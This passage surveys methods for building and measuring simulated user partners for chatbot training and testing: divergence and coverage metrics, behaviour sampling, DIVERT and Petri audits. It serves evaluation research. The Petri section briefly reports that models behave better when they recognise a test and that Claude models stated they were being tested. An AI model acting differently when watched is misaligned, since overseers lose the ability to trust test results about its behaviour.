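
The setting $\sigma$ determines how far apart two partners must be to count as different. Two partners at distance 1 score 1.64 if $\sigma$ is 1 and 1.98 if $\sigma$ is 0.5. A developer therefore has to fix $\sigma$ before comparing two sets of partners.

The Vendi score also needs no data from real users, so it rises with variety of any kind. Adding a simulated cook who answers only in Latin would raise it, even though the target is unlikely to meet such a user.

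### Matching the behaviour of real users

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared simulated users with real ones as whole populations. They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat and had each of 24 simulators pursue the same goals. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model describes the user's behaviour in each conversation under six headings: requests, responses to the assistant, background information, style, and two standard schemes for labelling what each message does, such as informing or asking. It has instructions to leave out the topic.
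2. An embedding model turns each description into a list of numbers.
3. An algorithm sorts the real and simulated descriptions together into 500 clusters of similar behaviour.
4. The researchers compare the share of real conversations in each cluster, $P(c)$, with the share of simulated ones, $Q(c)$.

When the researchers skipped the first step and used the raw conversations instead of descriptions, every simulator appeared close to real users, because the conversations shared subjects and words. To check the clusters, they showed 15 people sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another. The participants picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time.

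The comparison in the fourth step uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence:

$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)} \qquad\qquad \text{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

where $M$ is the average of $P$ and $Q$. $\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ is large when simulated users lack behaviour that real users show. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives a divergence that is large when simulated users do things that real users rarely do, which would catch the rhyming cook. The JS divergence responds to both faults. Triaridis's team adds *coverage*, the share of clusters containing real users that also contain at least one simulated user:

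$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\left|\{c: P(c)>0 \text{ and } Q(c)>0\}\right|}{\left|\{c:P(c)>0\}\right|}$$

These measures can give conflicting results when some kinds of user are rare. Suppose 70% of real users accept an answer, 28% ask a follow-up question and 2% get angry. If 70% of simulated users accept it, 30% ask a follow-up and none get angry, the JS divergence is only about 0.007, on a scale that runs up to 0.69 with natural logarithms. Coverage is two-thirds, because the simulated users show only two of the three reactions. But one angry conversation among 5,000 would raise coverage to 100%, so a developer needs both figures. With no angry simulated users, $\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ would be infinite. Mehri and colleagues avoid this by adding a small constant to each cluster, which also reduces the penalty for missing a rare kind of user.

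The researchers also compared the real users with other real users who had similar goals, to see how small the divergence can realistically get. The table shows some of the JS divergences.

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.423 | 0.608 |
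| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.469 | 0.615 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

Even the best simulators scored far from the figure for other real users, and the larger Llama model did worse than the smaller one. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the way coders reject a solution or ask for an alternative, but it failed to reproduce terse and commanding users. It also added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that real users seldom show.

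Part of the gap may arise because the real users talked to ChatGPT and the simulated users to a Qwen model, and people behave differently with different assistants. The comparison between real users doesn't have this problem, since they all talked to ChatGPT.

Combining simulators helps if they behave differently. Picking Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 at random for each coding conversation reduced the divergence to 0.226, lower than with either model alone. But mixing Gemma 4 31B and Claude Haiku 4.5, which behave much alike, gave 0.346, worse than the 0.297 for Gemma alone.

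A smaller divergence is not always better for training. Mehri's group points out that developers may want unusual or hostile users for stress tests, but its method counts such users as errors. The group did not test whether a closer match produces a better assistant.

### Sampling personas or sampling behaviour

*Mine, Sample, Render* uses the same protocol to test a way of producing more varied users. A language model can usually act out a behaviour if told to, but without that instruction it keeps producing the same few. The method therefore selects the behaviour outside the model.

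In the first stage, *mining*, GPT-5-mini compares real coding conversations in groups of up to 12 and lists how the users' behaviour differs, quoting evidence for each difference. The researchers used 600 WildChat conversations that were not in the test. After merging duplicates, they had a compact list of 84 behaviours and a detailed list of 465, which came from more permissive instructions. GPT-5-mini then labelled all 600 conversations. On the compact list, about 90% of users started without a greeting and 61% gave direct commands.

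The second stage, *sampling*, builds a profile by choosing one aspect of behaviour at a time, in random order. Each choice depends on the earlier ones, so that behaviours which go together in real users also go together in the profile. The probability of option $v$ is

$$P(v \mid S)=\frac{N_S(v)+0.2}{|S|+0.2\,k}$$

Here $S$ is the set of real conversations that match the earlier choices, $N_S(v)$ is the number of those that show option $v$, and $k$ is the number of options. If fewer than ten conversations match, the method ignores the less informative earlier choices until at least ten do. With three options and ten matching conversations, an option that appears in four of them has a probability of 4.2/10.6, or about 40%. One that appears in none still has a probability of about 2%, so the method can create users who were not in the data. The method rules out contradictions using a list of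 incompatible pairs drawn up by a language model.

In the last stage, *rendering*, the simulator receives the user's goal and the chosen behaviours, with short quotations from real users as examples, and then plays the user.

The researchers compared this with a prompt that gave only the goal, and with one that added a random persona from a subset of Persona Hub, 5,855 personas suited to coding. The table shows results for coding conversations, using the compact list of behaviours.

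| Simulator | JS: goal only | JS: persona | JS: sampled behaviour | Coverage: goal only | Coverage: persona | Coverage: sampled behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.587 | 0.616 | 0.532 | 46.5% | 40.1% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.517 | 0.537 | 0.309 | 63.5% | 58.5% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.636 | 0.653 | 0.366 | 29.9% | 25.6% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.607 | 0.617 | 0.328 | 40.2% | 35.7% | 78.2% |
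| Kimi K2.6 | 0.609 | 0.606 | 0.298 | 39.3% | 42.2% | 77.8% |

Four of the five simulators covered less of the range of real behaviour when given thousands of different personas than when given none. According to Triaridis and colleagues, the simulated users fell into similar patterns of behaviour. Sampled behaviours increased coverage for every simulator, though GPT-5-mini gained much less than the others. The detailed list gave similar results.

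This is more direct evidence than the studies of difficult customers for describing simulated users by their conduct rather than their identity. But the comparison gives sampled behaviours an advantage, because the researchers took them from WildChat, which also supplied the real users in the test. Persona Hub contains no information about how WildChat users behave. Testing behaviours from a different set of users would show how much of the gain depends on that match.

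Showing the model real examples may not be enough. In a simpler experiment, the group asked GPT-5-mini for weather reports for ten cities. The reports covered 21% of the weather combinations that really occurred. Adding 300 example reports to the prompt raised this to only 24%, while mining and sampling from the same reports raised it to 68%.

### Profiles taken from individual users

A developer with real conversations can also write one profile for each user. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model called UserRepGen to do this. It reads a conversation and describes the user's task and behaviour separately. During training, a simulator acts out the description, and a judge compares the result with the original conversation and explains what the description missed. UserRepGen uses this feedback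 to write a better description, then learns to produce that description from the conversation alone.

The group tested how well 700 simulated users preserved the variety of the originals, using Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, where a lower score means a closer match. The untrained model's profiles scored 0.389 when they described only the task and 0.315 when they also described behaviour. UserRepGen's profiles scored 0.273.

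Measuring only the variety of wording can mislead. With GRPO, one of the alternative training methods, Self-BLEU fell from 0.227 to 0.217, so the conversations became slightly more varied in wording, but JS divergence rose from 0.315 to 0.338, so the users' behaviour matched the originals less well.

Small differences in this test are uncertain because the method sorted only 1,400 original and simulated conversations into 500 clusters. With fewer than three conversations per cluster, even two samples of the same population would differ noticeably by chance. Two of the seven datasets also contain simulated conversations, so the test partly measures how well one simulated user can copy another.

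### What an average leaves out

A single divergence doesn't tell a developer what to fix. Liu's group compares users on eight separate dimensions: intent, feedback, emotion, personal information, knowledge, message length, language and errors. For labels such as positive or negative feedback, it uses the *total variation distance*:

$$\text{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_c\left|P(c)-Q(c)\right|$$

If 80% of real messages give no feedback, 5% praise and 15% complain, while the figures for simulated messages are 50%, 45% and 5%, the distance is 0.4, because 40% of the simulated messages would have to be relabeled to match the real ones. For numbers such as message length, the group uses the *Wasserstein distance*, the average change needed to turn one distribution into the other. For words per conversation, this distance was 60 for UserLM and 1,951 for GPT-5.2 with a detailed persona.

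The seven simulators were UserLM and three ordinary models, each run once with a generic persona and once with a persona written for the task, such as a newly diagnosed diabetic. Task-specific personas hardly changed how the simulated users gave feedback. For GPT-4o-mini, the distance from real users was 45.4% with a generic persona and 45.3% with a specific one, and for GPT-5.2 it was 27.5% and 27.3%. But for all three models, the specific personas made the mismatch in personal information much worse, because the simulated users revealed too much about themselves. This fits the results with Persona Hub, where personas also failed to make behaviour more realistic.

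A simulator can match real users well overall but miss how they vary from subject to subject. UserLM's expressions of emotion differed from those of real users by only 3% overall. But real users express sadness more often when writing songs than when inventing brand names, and UserLM did not reproduce that pattern. Liu and colleagues measured how closely simulators' expressions of emotion correlated with those of real users across the 16 subjects, and UserLM had the lowest correlation of the seven simulators, at 0.47. A developer training a chatbot for one subject should therefore measure the partners on that subject.

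### Whether the difference matters to the target

Two partners can behave differently and still call for the same reply. In this invented example, a judge scores two replies to each of three cooks.

| Partner | Explain the boiling point | Ask what he cooks in |
|---|---|---|
| Polite, with an open pot | 9 | 6 |
| Angry, with an open pot | 8 | 6 |
| Polite, with a pressure cooker | 3 | 9 |

The first two cooks would fall into different behavioural clusters, but explaining is the better reply to both. The first and third may write almost identical opening messages, but each needs a different reply. A developer can measure this by what a target would lose if it treated partner $j$ in the way that is best for partner $i$:

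$$L(i,j)=J_j(\pi_j^*)-J_j(\pi_i^*)$$

Here $\pi_i^*$ is the best policy for partner $i$ and $J_j$ is the expected score with partner $j$. The loss is 0 between the first two cooks and 6 when the target treats the third like the first. Finding the best policy for each partner would require a separate training run, so in practice a developer would compare a fixed set of replies or a few trained targets, as in the cross-simulator tests by Suh and colleagues. The measure also depends on the judge. If the judge does not score tone, the measure will not show that the angry cook needs a gentler explanation.

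Counting the failures that partners expose is easier. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) describes DIVERT, a method for finding more failures within the same budget. Tests of customer-service agents usually restart each task from the beginning, so much of each run repeats nearly identical greetings and identity checks. DIVERT first runs some complete conversations and saves the state of the agent and its software before every user message. A language model then picks the user message whose replacement would most change the rest of the conversation, and writes three alternatives that keep the user's goal. DIVERT continues from the saved state with the alternative least similar to the original.

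When GPT-OSS-120B played both agent and user, running six complete conversations per airline task exposed failures in 40 tasks. Running two complete conversations and four branches per task exposed failures in 43 tasks and used slightly fewer tokens. The number of failed conversations per 100,000 agent tokens was 15.2 with complete conversations only and 18.2 with branches.

The researchers also tested the parts of the method separately, running 12 conversations per task and averaging the results over airline, shop and telecom tasks. Branching alone, which reuses the start of a conversation, raised the rate from 13.6 to 15.1 failures per 100,000 tokens, but the number of tasks with a failure fell from 78 to 75. Asking for different user messages raised that number to 80, and choosing the least similar message raised it to 81. So most of the saving in tokens came from branching, while varied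 messages helped to find failures in more tasks. Chance may explain some of these small differences.

DIVERT also provides some evidence for measuring similarity with embeddings, because the alternative messages least similar to the original led to conversations that diverged more.

Some failures may be the simulated user's fault rather than the agent's. A judge model flagged the user as straying from the purpose of the task in 25% of branched cases and 28% of ordinary ones. Nakash and colleagues also don't compare the failures with those that real customers experience, unlike Zhu's team, who did this for Ash.

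### Partners kept out of training

Cross-simulator evaluation requires some partners that appear only in tests. Holding out random profiles is a weak test, because the same model plays them much as it plays the training profiles. A stricter test holds out a whole kind of pressure, such as every appeal to authority, or uses a simulator built by a different method. If the developer repeatedly uses the same held-out partners to choose between versions of the target, those partners gradually become part of its training.

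Automated audits can supply partners that a developer didn't write. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, gives an *auditor* model short instructions for a scenario. The auditor plays the user, and judge models score the transcript. *Petri 2.0* (2026) has 181 scenarios, 70 of them new, on subjects such as collusion between AI agents and conflicts between professional duties and ethics. In the published comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each ran every scenario as the auditor, which gave 362 transcripts per target model. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 scored each transcript.

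Such an audit tests mainly for serious misbehaviour, so a target model could pass it and still be curt with the cook or give in to him.

A held-out partner must also be believable, since many models behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic therefore added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's actions and sends back any that seem implausible to be rewritten. It also rewrote existing scenarios by hand. Together, the two changes led to a median reduction of 47% in how often Claude models said they were being tested. However, the changes also hid some of the temptations so well that several targets missed them. A more realistic scenario can therefore produce fewer failures even if the target is no safer.

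### One model family in several roles

Using the same family of models as partner, target and judge can make all of these tests too easy. A partner from the target's family may phrase its questions in the way the target handles best, and a judge from that family may miss a fault it shares with the target. Three judges that each miss a certain fault 20% of the time will all miss it in 0.8% of cases if their errors are independent, but in 20% if a shared weakness makes them miss it in the same cases.

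Even work on diversity often uses one model in several roles. One of the two main sets of DIVERT experiments used the same model as both agent and user. In its tests of how faithfully it reproduced individual users, UserRepGen used GPT-5.4 mini as the simulator, the assistant and the judge. In *Mine, Sample, Render*, GPT-5.4 replied to the simulated users and also described their behaviour for the measurements. The results may still be right, but an error shared by the roles would not show up in them.

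To look for such errors, a developer can change one role at a time. Suppose a new version of the target scores 10 points higher with a partner and judge from its own family. If the gain falls to 2 points when a judge from another family scores the same transcripts, much of it reflects the original judge's scoring preferences. If the gain falls only when the partner changes, the target has probably adapted to the original partner. Petri's two auditors and three judges allow such comparisons.

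Simulators built on different companies' models can still behave alike. Mehri's study of 24 simulators compared every pair on both coding and writing, for a total of 552 comparisons. Pairs from the same family tended to be the most alike, but they made up only 70 of the comparisons, and about 165 had a JS divergence below 0.10. Many simulators from different families therefore behaved far more like each other than like real users. A developer can use JS divergence to pick test partners that differ from the training partners, then check the results by having people talk to the target model.
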